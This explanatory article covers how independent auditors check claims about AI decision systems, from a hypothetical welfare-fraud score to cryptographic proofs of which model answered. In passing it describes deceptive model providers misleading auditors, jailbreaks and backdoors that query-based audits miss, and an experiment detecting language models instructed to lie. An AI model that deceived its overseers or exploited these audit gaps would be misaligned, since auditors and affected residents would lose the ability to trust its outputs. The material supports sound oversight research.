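# How outside experts can verify the way AI systems reach ethically sensitive decisions

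## What outside experts check and what access they can be given

Public bodies and companies use artificial intelligence (AI) systems to score, rank or select people in matters such as welfare, sentencing, medical care and military targeting. Many of the decisions that follow are ethically sensitive because they affect someone's rights, health, liberty or livelihood, or because they rest on a moral basis that people dispute. The system's operator usually describes how it works and says it is accurate. In an audit, an outside expert (the auditor) checks such claims against evidence. The auditor has the skills to judge the system and works for neither its developer nor its operator. How much the auditor can establish depends on what the operator has claimed and what it is willing to give access to.

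A hypothetical city pays housing benefit to 20,000 households and wants to find fraud. It buys a machine-learning model, a program whose decision rule is learned from past data rather than written by a programmer. The model takes 30 fields from each household's file, including income, rent and recent changes of address, and returns a risk score, the estimated probability that the household is committing fraud. If the score is above 0.2, the household is flagged, and a caseworker reads the file and decides whether to open an investigation. The city withholds part of the payment during an investigation. Rotterdam and Amsterdam have built models for this purpose, but a hypothetical one keeps the numbers simple.

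### Five claims about one system

The city publishes a page about its model. The page contains five claims:

1. The system that the auditor examined is the system in use.
2. The model uses the stated inputs in the stated way.
3. Its error rates are as the city reports them.
4. A caseworker reviews every flagged case before the city withholds money.
5. The rule for choosing whom to investigate is ethically justified.

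Auditors need evidence that the running system is the one they audited, because the supplier may ship an update after the audit ends. Kroll, Huey and colleagues pointed out in *Accountable Algorithms* (2016) that however much an operator discloses about a rule, people can still wonder whether it applied that rule in their own case. The usual evidence is a version identifier that the running system writes to its log and the auditor matches to the audited copy. For stronger evidence, Bluemke, Collins and colleagues (2023), in *Exploring the Relevance of Data Privacy-Enhancing Technologies for AI Governance Use Cases*, suggest a trusted registry of audited models, with cryptographic evidence that a given prediction came from the registered one. Inferring a model's identity from its behaviour is less dependable. According to *CertClaim* (2026), existing tests either wrongly flag honest providers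 after permitted changes to a deployment or miss models derived from the one claimed.

The second item on the city's page is the model's mode of action, meaning which inputs it uses and how it turns them into a decision. Suppose the city states that nationality is not among the 30 fields and that a higher income never raises the score. Neither the source code nor the training data is enough to verify these claims. Kroll and colleagues explain that a machine-learning system's code shows the method of learning but not the rule that the data produced. Cen and Alur (2024) stress in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* that the same data, or the same training procedure, can yield many models that differ in accuracy and fairness, so an auditor has to examine the particular model that resulted.

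To calculate error rates, an auditor needs outcomes as well as the model's scores. Suppose 500 of the 20,000 households are committing fraud, and the model flags 300 of them together with 975 honest ones. The false positive rate, the share of honest households that the model wrongly flags, is 975 out of 19,500, or 5 percent. Yet 975 of the 1,275 flagged households, about three in four, have done nothing wrong. Publishing only the 5 percent figure would be accurate, but it would leave out what many residents would most want to know. The auditor must also ask what "fraud" means in the data. The city knows about fraud only in households it has investigated, so its past findings are a proxy for actual fraud. Huang and Grote (2026), in *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability*, warn that such proxies can diverge from what they are supposed to measure, as health costs do from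 health needs.

An auditor comparing groups must also choose a measure. If the false positive rate is 4 percent for one group and 9 percent for another, the five-point difference is a fairness gap, but the auditor could equally compare average scores or how often flags turn out to be right. *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (Vadlamani, Srinivasan and Parthasarathy, 2026) describes a dispute over a risk score in American courts, in which the critics and the developer disagreed about fairness because they applied different criteria. Auditors can therefore check a claim about error rates only when it specifies the measure used.

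The claim about caseworkers concerns people, so examining the inside of the model can't help check it. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao et al., 2026) lists what a claim of this type must specify before anyone can check it: the policy and its version, the actions and period the claim covers, the records that would settle it and who writes them, and the rule for reaching a verdict. For the city, the claim might become "Every household whose payment the city cut in March had an earlier caseworker decision under version 3 of the review policy." The auditor then needs two records kept by different people, the review log and the payment office's list of cuts. A single cut with no earlier decision in a complete review log contradicts the claim, while supporting it requires a matching decision for every cut. If the city has lost a week of the log, the verdict should be "undecidable".

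The second record is still needed even if the log is tamper-proof, because tamper-proofing cannot reveal an event that was never logged. Zhao and colleagues cite an experiment on AI agents in which a cryptographic chain over the agent software's own log caught none of 28 planted omissions and fabrications, while a log outside that software caught all 28. Even two perfect records showing that a caseworker approved the decision cannot show that the caseworker understood it.

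### Why inspection cannot settle the ethical claim

Even if the auditor confirms everything so far, the rule may not be justified. In *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability*, Freiesleben, Meding and König (2026) describe this kind of decision as a comparison in which the system acts when the estimated probability exceeds a threshold. Some decisions will be wrong wherever the operator sets the threshold, and they hold that choosing the acceptable risk of error is an ethical decision.

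Let *p* be the probability of fraud, *B* the harm of missing a fraud and *C* the harm of flagging an honest household. Flagging does less expected harm than leaving the household alone when *pB* > (1 − *p*)*C*, or *p* > *C*/(*B* + *C*). The city's threshold of 0.2 fits this formula only if *B* = 4*C*. So an auditor who finds 0.2 in the settings can report that, if the scores are accurate probabilities, the city is acting as though a missed fraud were four times as bad as a needless flag. The auditor can't learn from the system whether four is the right number, let alone whether a city may withhold rent money on suspicion at all. Kroll and colleagues make the general point that what they call procedural regularity, the consistent application of an announced rule, does not guarantee that the rule is good policy.

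The ethical claim still depends on the factual ones. Huang and Grote treat reliability as close to a precondition of moral justification, since a model with unreliable output will almost inevitably fail demands of fairness or legitimacy. The other factual claims on the city's page matter for the same reason. A defence that relies on caseworkers to protect honest households from the model's mistakes fails if the payment records show cuts that no caseworker had approved. If the supplier has replaced the model, the published error rates don't describe the one in use. An auditor can check whether the facts behind the ethical claim are true, but how to weigh the harms remains for the city, its residents and the courts to argue over.

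### Verifiability and the words around it

Verifiability is the degree to which an outside expert can establish whether a claim about a system is true from evidence rather than the operator's word. This definition follows *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (Brundage, Avin et al., 2020), which calls a claim verifiable if it is falsifiable and if evidence and argument can bear on how likely it is to be true. The paper adds that some important claims cannot be verified. Because verifiability applies to individual claims, a claim about a system's error rate can be highly verifiable while a claim about the same system's review procedure is barely verifiable. Writers often confuse verifiability with several related terms that mean something else.

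Transparency is the availability of information about a system's design, data and use. Even complete transparency can leave a claim unverifiable. Imagine that the city also investigates 50 households a year at random and publishes the code that draws them. Outsiders can see that the program uses a random number, but they cannot tell whether the draw was honest. As an article on the LSE blog notes about computerised lotteries, the randomness comes from the machine's surroundings, such as the time of day, which the code does not contain.

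Explainability concerns whether people can understand how a system reaches its outputs. An auditor can verify a model's error rate even if no one understands how the model works. The auditor only needs a large enough set of cases with known outcomes that resembles the cases the model will be used on. Huang and Grote describe this as the standard way to establish reliability in machine learning, and with this method a model's opacity does not affect the result.

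*Can AI be Auditable?* (Verma, Padh and Thelisson, 2025) defines auditability as the capacity of a system, including the processes around it, to be evaluated systematically and independently against standards fixed in advance. A system can have that capacity even when a claim about it is too vague to test. New York City requires a yearly bias audit of automated hiring tools, and the rules specify which rates the auditor must calculate. Cen and Alur observe that the rules do not specify whether the audit covers the tool alone or the whole hiring process around it. An employer can pass such an audit and announce that its hiring is unbiased without having verified that claim.

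A decision is reviewable if the records are good enough to reconstruct it. Cobbe, Lee and Singh (2021), in *Reviewable Automated Decision-Making*, want those records to cover staff as well as software, from the commissioning of a system through model building and daily use to later investigation. They take the idea from English administrative law, where courts generally review whether the process was correct, not whether the outcome was right. But complete, orderly records can still be false, as when a caseworker ticks "reviewed" on forty files in a minute. Brandes (2026) argues in *Record Sufficiency* that a false record can pass every formal check and that only something outside the record can expose it. Brandes also cites a survey of 100 practitioners, some of whom described colleagues falsifying records.

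Huang and Grote define contestability as giving the person affected by a decision enough information to demand that the operator revoke it. *Regulating for AI Legitimacy* (2026) offers a more institutional test, which is whether the person can see how to challenge the decision, get a prompt and impartial review, and receive an explanation and a remedy. Suppose a family's file lists a lodger who left two years ago. The family produces the old tenancy agreement, the corrected score falls below 0.2, and the city drops the case. Freiesleben and colleagues count wrong information of this sort among the few kinds of evidence that warrant a reversal. The family has successfully contested the decision without verifying any of the city's claims about its model. Conversely, proof that the model's false positive rate is 5 percent would not have shown whether the family's own case was a false positive.

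### Levels of access

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes four kinds of access. With black-box access, the auditor can only send inputs and see outputs. In the city's case, that means inventing a household, noting its score, changing one field and noting the score again. Grey-box access adds some internal information, such as output probabilities or some activations (the intermediate values a neural network computes to produce its output). If the city's interface returned only "flag" or "no flag", the probability behind the flag would be grey-box information.

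White-box access lets the auditor run the model and inspect everything inside it, including its activations and its weights, the numbers set by training. The auditor can also fine-tune the model, which means training it a little further, to see what it can be made to do. Outside-the-box access covers material about the system: source code, documentation, training data, logs, deployment details and the developer's internal test results. The two kinds of access are independent, so an auditor may have all of this material without being able to query the model, or have the weights without knowing where the training data came from.

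Another arrangement, remote execution, is useful when the data are confidential. The auditor writes the tests, the operator runs them, and only aggregate results come back. The city's auditor might write a script that counts wrongly flagged households by district, and receive a table of counts without seeing any household's file. Casper and colleagues describe a variant in which auditors develop their tests on mock versions of the model and data before submitting them to run on the real ones. Because the operator controls the machine, the auditor needs some assurance that the script ran unaltered, on the real files and on the model in use. Black-box tests raise a similar problem. An auditor who works through the provider's own interface sees only answers and, as *Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers* (2026) points out, has no knowledge of the model behind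 them.

An auditor's level of access usually depends on who the auditor is. According to Vadlamani and colleagues, internal teams typically have white-box access, trusted third parties have grey-box access, regulators have something between the two, and independent researchers and civil society groups have black-box access. Researchers dispute whether black-box access is enough for a serious audit, but the answer depends on the claim being checked.

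| Claim | Least access that can test it | What the auditor does |
|---|---|---|
| The audited system is the one in use | Outside-the-box: deployment records and run logs | Matches version identifiers in the logs to the audited copy |
| It uses the stated inputs in the stated way | White-box, plus documents that define the input fields | Traces how the trained model turns each field into a score |
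| Its error rates are as reported | Remote execution on case files with known outcomes | Recounts right and wrong flags, overall and by group |
| Staff review flagged cases as described | Outside-the-box: the review log and a second record from another office | Matches every payment cut to an earlier decision |
| The rule is ethically justified | No level of access is sufficient | Tests the four factual claims and states the value judgments that remain |

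The table gives the least access that could support each claim, but refuting a claim can take less. For example, an auditor with black-box access can disprove the claim that a higher income never raises the score by finding two invented households that differ only in income, where the richer one scores higher. To confirm the claim for every possible household, the auditor would have to try them all or look inside the system. An auditor who already has a good set of cases with known outcomes can also estimate error rates through black-box queries, without the city's files.

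### Why operators refuse

Suppliers usually object that access would expose trade secrets. Cen and Alur consider the training procedure arguably the most valuable intellectual property in a commercial AI system, and the law sometimes protects such secrets. Under California's consumer privacy act, for example, the rules on risk assessment do not require a business to reveal them. The city's concern is the privacy of residents whose files record incomes, illnesses and family circumstances. Security is also a concern, because a thief could misuse a leaked model and people who learn the decision rule could game it. Because of the risk of gaming, Kroll and colleagues accept that the selection of tax returns for audit may have to stay partly secret.

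These are all better reasons against publication than against a confidential audit. For example, a fraudster cannot game a rule that only the auditor has read. Casper and colleagues list safeguards already used in other fields, including secure rooms on the developer's premises and the confidentiality duties of financial auditors, and they note that the International Atomic Energy Agency sends inspectors into nuclear facilities. They also mention that deeper access could expose poor performance or careless risk management and create legal liability, which are reasons an operator is less likely to state when refusing access. Remote execution addresses much of the privacy objection because no resident's file leaves the city. It does not help an auditor who needs to see the weights, and the supplier's claim to secrecy remains an obstacle to that access.

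## What can be proved mathematically about a decision system

By querying a system, an auditor who never sees its weights can prove some claims outright and others within a margin of error that can be calculated beforehand. Cryptography also allows an operator to prove which model made a decision while keeping that model secret. Both kinds of proof rest on assumptions, which the auditor has to check by other means.

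### How many cases a comparison needs

Suppose residents of the hypothetical city suspect that its model flags households in one district more often than in another. The auditor draws households at random from each district, submits their files and compares the shares that the model flags. The two shares will differ a little by chance, so the auditor must decide in advance how many files to draw. The standard formula for the number of cases per group is

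*n* = (*a* + *b*)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

where *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the flag rates that the auditor wants to tell apart. The constant *a* controls the risk of a false alarm. At 95 percent confidence, an auditor comparing two districts with equal rates will wrongly report a difference 5 percent of the time, and *a* is 1.96. The constant *b* controls the risk of missing a real difference. At 80 percent power the auditor detects a difference of the stated size four times in five, and *b* is 0.842.

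For rates of 10 and 12 percent, the squared term is 7.85, the bracket is 0.09 + 0.1056 = 0.1956, and the squared gap is 0.0004, so the auditor needs about 3,840 households from each district. Because the formula divides by the square of the gap, small differences take many more cases to detect. Telling 10 percent from 11 takes about 14,750 cases per group, whereas telling 10 percent from 20 takes about 200. An auditor who can score every household in both districts can count the difference directly and doesn't need the formula. The formula matters when the operator limits queries, or when the auditor wants to compare false positive rates and few households have known outcomes.

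A sample may also be too small to show whether a system complies, so the auditor needs a rule for such cases. Cen and Alur treat an audit as a hypothesis test, in which the auditor presumes one answer and gives it up only if the evidence against it is strong enough. Suppose the law allows a hiring tool a gap of at most three percentage points between the rates at which it selects men and women. The employer hands over 1,000 applications from men and 1,000 from women, and the tool selected 12 percent of the men and 10 percent of the women. The 95 percent confidence interval for the true gap runs from about −0.7 to 4.7 points. That range includes both legal and illegal gaps, so the auditor must keep the initial presumption, whether it was compliance or violation. With 10,000 applications from each group and the same rates, the interval would shrink to about 1.1 to 2.9 points, and the tool would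 pass under either presumption.

The auditor's starting presumption affects what operators disclose. Cen and Alur observe that if the auditor presumes an employer is compliant, the employer does best to release as little data as possible, while an employer presumed noncompliant has a reason to release more. New York City's rules on hiring tools call for enough data to make the audit "statistically significant" but do not say which presumption the auditor should start from. This omission matters because a statistical test can only reject its presumption, not confirm it.

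The more groups an auditor tests, the greater the risk of a false alarm. If an auditor makes 20 independent comparisons, each with a 5 percent risk of a false alarm, the chance of at least one is 64 percent. Cen and Alur add that reusing the same data from one audit to the next invalidates the basic statistical guarantees.

### Rare failures

Some claims are about failures that should almost never happen, such as the model giving a household a very high score because one field is blank. If the true failure rate is *p*, the chance of seeing no failure in *n* random queries is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 0.05 and solving gives *p* ≈ 3/*n*, which statisticians call the rule of three. An auditor who sees no failure in 3,000 random queries can say with 95 percent confidence that the failure rate is below about 0.1 percent. In a city with 20,000 households, that could still mean up to about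 20 failures.

The bound holds only for cases like the ones sampled. If the auditor sampled last year's files and the city has since changed who qualifies for housing benefit, the bound no longer applies to the people the model now scores. Random testing is also impractical for finding very rare failures. A failure that affects one case in a million has a 0.3 percent chance of appearing in 3,000 queries, and an auditor would need three million queries without a failure to show that the failure rate is below one in a million.

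### Why matching outputs need not mean the same mode of action

A model with 15 yes/no inputs has 2¹⁵ = 32,768 possible cases, and an auditor can submit all of them. Cen and Alur note in *AI Auditing and the Access Question*, an earlier version of their argument, that this recovers the exact behaviour of a deterministic system, which always returns the same output for the same input. The auditor can then determine with certainty whether, for instance, answering "yes" to having moved recently ever raises the score.

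A system with 60 yes/no inputs has about 10¹⁸ possible cases. At a million queries a second, testing them all would take more than 36,000 years, so the auditor has to sample. Two models could agree except when 20 of the inputs each have a particular value, which happens in about one in a million of the possible cases. A random sample of 3,000 would miss the difference 99.7 percent of the time, and the auditor would wrongly conclude that the models follow the same rule.

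Assumptions about a model's form can reduce the number of queries an auditor needs. If the auditor knows that the score is a sum with a fixed weight for each "yes", 61 queries determine the whole 60-input model: one with every answer set to "no", and one for each input switched to "yes" on its own. But the auditor can't confirm from those queries that the score has this form. Someone who can read the weights can confirm it, and may need very little else. If the city's score is a weighted sum, a higher income never raises it for any possible household exactly when the weight on income is zero or negative.

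Even a complete table of a model's outputs does not fully show how the model produces them. Suppose two models produce the same 32,768 outputs. One calculates a score directly from facts about address and family, while the other uses those facts to estimate whether the household is of foreign origin and bases the score on that estimate. Experts cannot tell the models apart by querying them, although many people would object to the second even if they accepted the first.

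### The dispute over black-box access

Casper and colleagues argue that black-box access is insufficient for a rigorous audit, partly because auditors cannot try every possible input. Auditors instead choose queries by rules of thumb, and such queries are unreliable at finding failures outside the usual test sets, including jailbreaks (prompts that get a language model past its safety training) and backdoors (behaviour that only a particular trigger sets off). They also hold that, in general, no finite number of queries can guarantee anything about a black-box system without further assumptions. The table for the 15-input model is complete only on the assumptions that the system is deterministic and that the auditor has the full list of inputs, so the model is not really a counterexample.

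Casper and colleagues also argue that results depend on the auditor's choice of queries, so a system can pass simple statistical tests for discrimination and still reason in a biased way. An auditor with black-box access also can't study the parts of a system separately. When a chatbot refuses a request, for example, the auditor can't tell whether the model declined or a separate filter blocked the answer, and the operator might later remove the filter. Casper and colleagues consider explanations built from queries alone unreliable. They add that black-box findings do little to help developers fix a model, because training it on its known failures can leave the cause in place.

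Casper and colleagues also argue that deeper access gives auditors evidence that queries cannot. With the weights, an auditor can calculate how to change an input to make a failure more likely, instead of guessing. Fine-tuning can bring out dangerous abilities that training had suppressed. Deeper access can also help auditors test for sycophancy, the tendency of a language model to pander to its user. With queries alone, an auditor who wants to show that a model does not adapt its answers to the user's politics can only collect cases in which it didn't. If a classifier working from the model's activations cannot tell conservative users from liberal ones, that is stronger evidence that the model won't treat them differently. Casper and colleagues believe that legal safeguards could reduce the risk of leaks by auditors to about the level that developers already accept with their own employees.

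The premise about the number of inputs is mathematically sound, but the claim that deeper access fills the gap depends much more on the model. If the model is a risk score made of 30 weights, an expert can settle a claim about every possible case by reading it. Having the weights of a large neural network is far from enough to understand it, and Casper and colleagues concede that thorough analysis at that scale is an open problem.

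Cen and Alur start from the premise that an auditor cannot determine how a deployed model behaves from its training data, training procedure or architecture. Access to the trained model makes this possible, and black-box access is the least intrusive form. It exposes no code or data, still works after the developer changes the architecture, is cheap enough to repeat, and lets the auditor test situations that have not yet arisen. Cen and Alur conclude that auditors should always have at least black-box access. Whether they need more depends on the claim they are checking. To compare selection rates under New York City's rules, an auditor may need only queries and a realistic set of applicants.

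The results of a black-box audit are guaranteed to be faithful to the system's behaviour in practice only if the auditor has separate evidence that the tested system is the deployed one, because audited parties can mislead auditors. Cen and Alur overstate this advantage by listing it without that condition, although they include resistance to manipulation among the questions for future work.

The two positions are compatible, since a minimum can be necessary without being enough. In their earlier version, Cen and Alur reply to Casper and colleagues and accept that weights, gradients and source code allow a deeper audit. Both sides agree that queries reveal little about how to correct a fault. Cen and Alur add that queries cannot reveal a developer's intentions, which much of American law considers when assigning blame. To show what other material can add, they cite Facebook's News Feed algorithm.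 Around 2017, one of its objectives gave emoji reactions five times the weight of a "like", which amplified emotional content. Facebook did not detect the problem until 2019, and an earlier audit of the training procedure might have led it to question the weighting.

Researchers disagree about how much access auditors should get by default. Casper and colleagues want deeper access wherever the public wants closer scrutiny. Cen and Alur would grant only as much as the particular test requires, and they worry more about trade secrets. In an earlier version of their paper, they suggest that a cap on queries might be appropriate, because an auditor with enough queries could reconstruct the model. Such a cap would rule out exhaustive testing, which is the only way to settle a claim about every case using queries alone. Cen and Alur seem to be right for claims about average outcomes, such as flag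 rates, while Casper and colleagues seem to be right for claims that something never happens or that a model decides for a stated reason.

### How an operator can prove which model decided

Part of the demand for access comes from a narrower worry, that the model now deciding is not the one the auditor examined. The operator can answer this worry without opening the model to anyone. A decade ago, Kroll and colleagues proposed that public bodies use cryptographic commitments and zero-knowledge proofs to show that they had applied an announced rule consistently. For the city's fraud model, the procedure would have four steps:

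1. Commitment: before scoring anyone, the city puts the model's weights and a secret random number through a hash function, a program that turns any file into a short fingerprint, and publishes the result. The city cannot later swap in other weights, because nobody knows how to find a second set with the same fingerprint. The random number stops outsiders from guessing the weights and testing their guesses.
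2. Query: a household's file goes into the model, which returns a score of, say, 0.31.
3. Proof: the city computes a further file, the proof, from the weights, the household's data and the steps of the calculation.
4. Check: the auditor, or the household, runs a public program on the fingerprint, the household's data, the score and the proof. The program accepts only if the committed weights give 0.31 for that household, apart from a negligible chance of error. It never needs the weights.

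The check is practical because verifying arithmetic can take far less work than doing it. Neural networks consist mostly of matrix multiplications. Multiplying two matrices *A* and *B*, each with 4,096 rows and columns, takes about 69 billion multiplications by the ordinary method. To test whether a matrix *C* is their product, a checker can pick a random list of numbers *r* and compare *A*(*Br*) with *Cr*, which takes about 50 million multiplications. If *C* is wrong, the two results almost certainly differ. Modern proof systems apply similar random tests to the whole calculation, and the checker works from commitments instead of the matrices themselves. The random numbers come from hashing what the operator has already committed to, so the operator can't pick numbers that would hide an error.

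These systems calculate with remainders after division by a large prime number, so different numbers can count as equal. With the prime 7, for example, 3 × 5 equals 1, because 15 leaves a remainder of 1. *Sable* (Solberg, 2026), a proof system for language models, therefore sets limits on every quantity in the calculation, so that an equation can hold between remainders only if it also holds between ordinary whole numbers.

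*Privacy-Preserving Mechanisms Enable Cheap Verifiable Inference of LLMs* (2026) defines a zero-knowledge proof as one that convinces the verifier that a statement is true and reveals nothing beyond the proof itself. The prover does this by mixing random numbers into the values the verifier sees. Solberg's proofs are not zero-knowledge, and Solberg estimates that a company using them with secret weights would leak the weights after about 20,000 proofs. Sable is therefore intended for models whose weights are already public.

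The city can also use commitments to show that it chose households for random investigation honestly, which it cannot show by publishing its code. The city first commits to a secret number, and an outside body then announces its own. If the program uses both numbers to draw 50 households, neither party can steer the result. Once the city reveals its number, anyone with the list of households can repeat the draw.

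The same method can verify statistics as well as single decisions. South, Camuto and colleagues (2024) prove a model's outputs over a whole dataset and combine the proofs into an attestation that a model with fixed, private weights reaches a stated level of performance or fairness. *Certified but Private* (2026) cites other systems, including FairProof and FairZK, built to prove fairness without disclosing the model. In principle, the city could also prove that the weight on income is not positive without revealing its value.

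### Proofs about a model that is not quite the one in use

Most proof systems for language models require exact whole-number arithmetic, but commercial models use rounded decimals, and their results can vary with the order in which the hardware adds numbers. A tiny variation may change one token, the word fragment a model produces at each step, and therefore all the text after it. Solberg therefore converts the model into a whole-number version, and the proof applies to that version. On one standard text collection, the converted version of Qwen2.5-32B, a model with about 32 billion weights, chose the same next token as the original in 86.3 percent of positions. For two newer models, the converted versions scored within two percentage points of the originals on tests of general knowledge and school mathematics.

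A provider that wants such a guarantee has to serve the converted model. Song (2026), in *FlashProve-Next*, considers this a fundamental defect because a provider that honestly runs the original model may be unable to produce a proof. In Song's alternative, the provider runs the original model as usual and commits to a record of the calculation. The proof covers randomly chosen pieces of that record, each of which must be correct to within normal rounding error.

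Random checks give a weaker guarantee, which can be calculated with the reasoning behind the rule of three. If a fraction *s* of the work is wrong, *k* random checks all miss it with probability (1 − *s*)ᵏ. For *s* = 0.5 and *k* = 105 this is 2⁻¹⁰⁵, still negligible even if the provider could try 2⁶⁴ times. Song's default settings use 105 checks in each of three categories, or 315 in all. They guarantee detection only when at least half of the computation, weighted by the compute it takes, or half of the generated tokens is wrong. Lowering that threshold to a tenth takes 2,073 checks in all. A threshold of half may be adequate for catching a provider that has replaced an expensive model with a cheap one, but it is very loose for a decision about someone's rent, where a single wrong number can matter.

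### Secure hardware

Secure hardware is a less demanding way to check which software is running. A trusted execution environment is a part of a processor whose contents the machine's owner can't read or alter. When the environment starts, the chip computes a fingerprint of the software loaded into it and signs the fingerprint with a key that traces back to the manufacturer. The auditor checks the signature and compares the fingerprint with the audited version's. Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, describes a related use in which only servers verified as trustworthy can read users' data.

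This arrangement can also strengthen remote execution. If the auditor's script and the model run inside the sealed environment, the chip's signature can cover both. *Attestable Audits* (2025) tested the idea on safety benchmarks and reports that running the model on ordinary processors inside secure enclaves cost 21.7 times as much as running it on a graphics processor and was 100 times slower. These figures reflect the change of processor as well as the added security, so they are a poor guide to how secure graphics processors would perform. The extra cost and delay also matter less for a small risk score, which runs quickly on an ordinary processor.

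With secure hardware, the auditor trusts the chip's manufacturer instead of the operator. According to Song, that trust covers the manufacturer's master keys, the chip's built-in software, and its resistance to attacks that infer secrets from physical signs such as timing. A cryptographic proof depends instead on mathematical assumptions, such as the difficulty of finding two files with the same fingerprint, and on a correct implementation.

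### What the proofs cost

Proofs for large language models take much less computation to produce than they did in 2024. That computation was the main obstacle, and in September 2026 *Beyond Training* (2026) still judged it orders of magnitude too expensive for commercial use with the most advanced models. None of the four vendors it examined sold such proofs. Two months later, Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) introduced FlashProve, an open-source prototype that hides the model's weights. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic’s FlashProve can prove which AI model really answered you*, reports that the only earlier proof for the same model took 14.3 hours per 1,000 tokens. FlashProve takes about nine seconds per 1,000 tokens on a single H100, a data-centre graphics processor.

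The table compares FlashProve with Sable and zkLLM, a 2024 zero-knowledge system that *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) measured. The models, text lengths and machines differ, so the times show roughly how long these systems take but can't be used to rank them.

| System | Model | Text covered | Time to prove | Proof size | Time to check |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
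| zkLLM (2024) | Llama-2, 7 billion parameters | One run of the model | 388 seconds | 183 kB | 2.4 seconds |
| Sable (2026) | Qwen2.5, 32 billion | 4,096 tokens | 92.5 seconds | 135 MiB | 19 seconds |
| FlashProve (2026) | Llama 4 Maverick, 400 billion | 1,024 tokens | About 9 seconds each, in batches of 24 | 19 MB | 17 seconds |

Proving a run of Llama 4 Maverick takes less computation than the model's size suggests, because it uses only about 16 billion of its parameters for any one token. Proving still takes far more computation than running a model. According to Constantin, Anthropic puts the GPU time at 70 to 95 times that of normal use. Solberg puts the ratio for Sable at between 41 and 50, and the cost at 6.4 cents for a request of 4,096 tokens. Song's sampling method took about 450 seconds of GPU time for a model with 0.6 billion parameters, but Song has not yet proved that the version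 used is zero-knowledge.

Checks can be much faster if the operator gives up some secrecy. The protocol in *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* commits to a record of the computation in 5.8 milliseconds, and the client needs about 12 milliseconds to check a proof. But the proof covers only the neurons along a path through the network, and it reveals the weights on that path.

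Systems that score people are usually far smaller than any of these models. *Bits Under ZK-LLM* (2026) measured proving times on ordinary processors for GPT-2, a language model from 2019. With 16 tokens of text, the mean was about 104 seconds for the smallest version tested and 526 seconds for the largest. A fraud model that combines 30 fields needs a tiny fraction of that arithmetic. The computation required is therefore unlikely to stop operators from providing proofs for most welfare or sentencing scores.

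### What a valid proof leaves open

A valid proof shows that a committed model produced a given output from a given input, but not that the input is true. If a household's file still lists a lodger who has left, the city can produce a valid proof of the wrong score. For language models that consult outside tools, Song likewise excludes the truth of the tools' answers, which may be false even if the model processed them correctly.

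Proofs also differ in how much of a reply they cover. According to Solberg, FlashProve's default setting proves a single token, the model's most likely continuation of a stretch of text. An optional setting checks every token of a stored reply, but against a looser standard. Neither setting establishes that the reply is complete. Sable's proofs cover the whole reply, including the rule for when to stop and any random choices made in generating it. The proof software may also contain errors. Anthropic's team used Lean, a program that checks mathematical proofs, to verify FlashProve's protocol, but has only tested the code that carries it out.

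A commitment also does not show that the model is any good. An operator can commit to an inaccurate or discriminatory model and prove that each output came from it. The proof becomes useful once someone has examined the model, because it ties their findings to later decisions. *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026), a report published by the research organisation FAR.AI, says it is technically tractable with current methods for an auditor to tell whether the running model is the one that third parties evaluated or a modified version to which their results no longer apply. In the city's case, the auditor would examine the weights once, in a secure room, and compute their fingerprint. Each later proof would show that the same weights had produced the score.

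The auditor would still need the payment records to find out whether the city acted on that score and whether a caseworker reviewed the file first. An attested error rate also depends on the data used to measure it. South and colleagues' method can prove that a model reached a stated accuracy on a particular dataset, but if the city's past investigations missed most fraud in one district, the proof will confirm a figure based on bad labels. The proof also doesn't establish which fairness measure to use, and different measures can conflict. The city could prove to every household that it had applied the 0.2 threshold as announced, and residents could still reasonably object that 0.2 was too low to justify withholding rent money.

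## Experiments on how much access an auditor needs

A formula can give the number of queries a simple comparison takes, but it can't predict how often an auditor with a given kind of access will find a fault. To measure that, researchers have an auditor search models whose faults the researchers already know. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026) jointly varied access to the model, the number of queries, and the auditor's computing capacity.

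### Three tasks for an automated auditor

The experiments used a probe, a small neural network, in place of human auditors. The researchers trained it on examples that paired what an auditor would receive with the correct finding, then tested it on examples they had held back. To give the probe more access, they added the raw score behind the model's answer, and then the activations of its hidden layers (the stages of calculation between input and output), starting with the layer nearest the output. To represent an auditor with more computing capacity, they used a larger probe.

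In one task, the probe estimated a fairness gap, the difference between two groups in the share of positive predictions. Goyal and colleagues trained 1,650 small yes/no classifiers on synthetic data, adjusting the training so that some had wide gaps and others almost none. Each classifier had five inputs, one of which marked group membership. The probe received between 4 and 100 queries with the classifier's answers. Its score was the mean absolute error, the average difference between the estimated and true gaps.

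Another task was to detect misreported answers. The probe received a query and the answer a developer had reported for it, and had to determine whether the model had given that answer to that query or to some other input. This task used 1,500 similar classifiers, and half the reported answers were genuine. The measure was AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the chance that the probe rates a randomly chosen false answer as more suspicious than a randomly chosen genuine one. A score of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect.

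For the remaining task, lie detection, the researchers used four real language models with 24 to 72 billion parameters. The replies came from Liars' Bench, a public collection that labels each reply as honest or a lie. In each conversation, a user asked whether a statement was true, and in some conversations the model had a hidden instruction to deceive. A reply counted as a lie if the model had that instruction and gave a wrong answer about a statement it otherwise judged correctly. The probe received the question and the reply but not the instruction.

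| Task and measure | More queries | More access | Larger probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fairness gap (error, lower is better) | Error falls by 0.04 to 0.10, given a probe of moderate size or larger | Error falls by 0.01 to 0.03 | Error falls by 0.02 to 0.10 |
| Misreported answers (AUROC) | Helps up to about 100 queries per model | Rises from 0.50 to about 0.69 on average | Rarely helps |
| Lies (AUROC) | Rises by about 0.17 without hidden layers, 0.06 with them | Rises by 0.13 with the layer nearest the output, and by 0.01 or less with each further layer | Rises by at most 0.035 |

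The fairness result is unsurprising, because the gap is a property of the model's outputs, which the auditor already has. The auditor just needs more of them. If a model approves half of each group, the true gap is zero, but an auditor who queries two people per group and subtracts one approval rate from the other will be off by 0.375 on average. With 50 people per group, the average error falls to about 0.08. The trained probe gained less from extra queries than this simple method would, presumably because it was trained on 1,155 other models and can predict a typical gap when it has few outputs to use. Even 100 queries is a small audit according to the sample-size formula.

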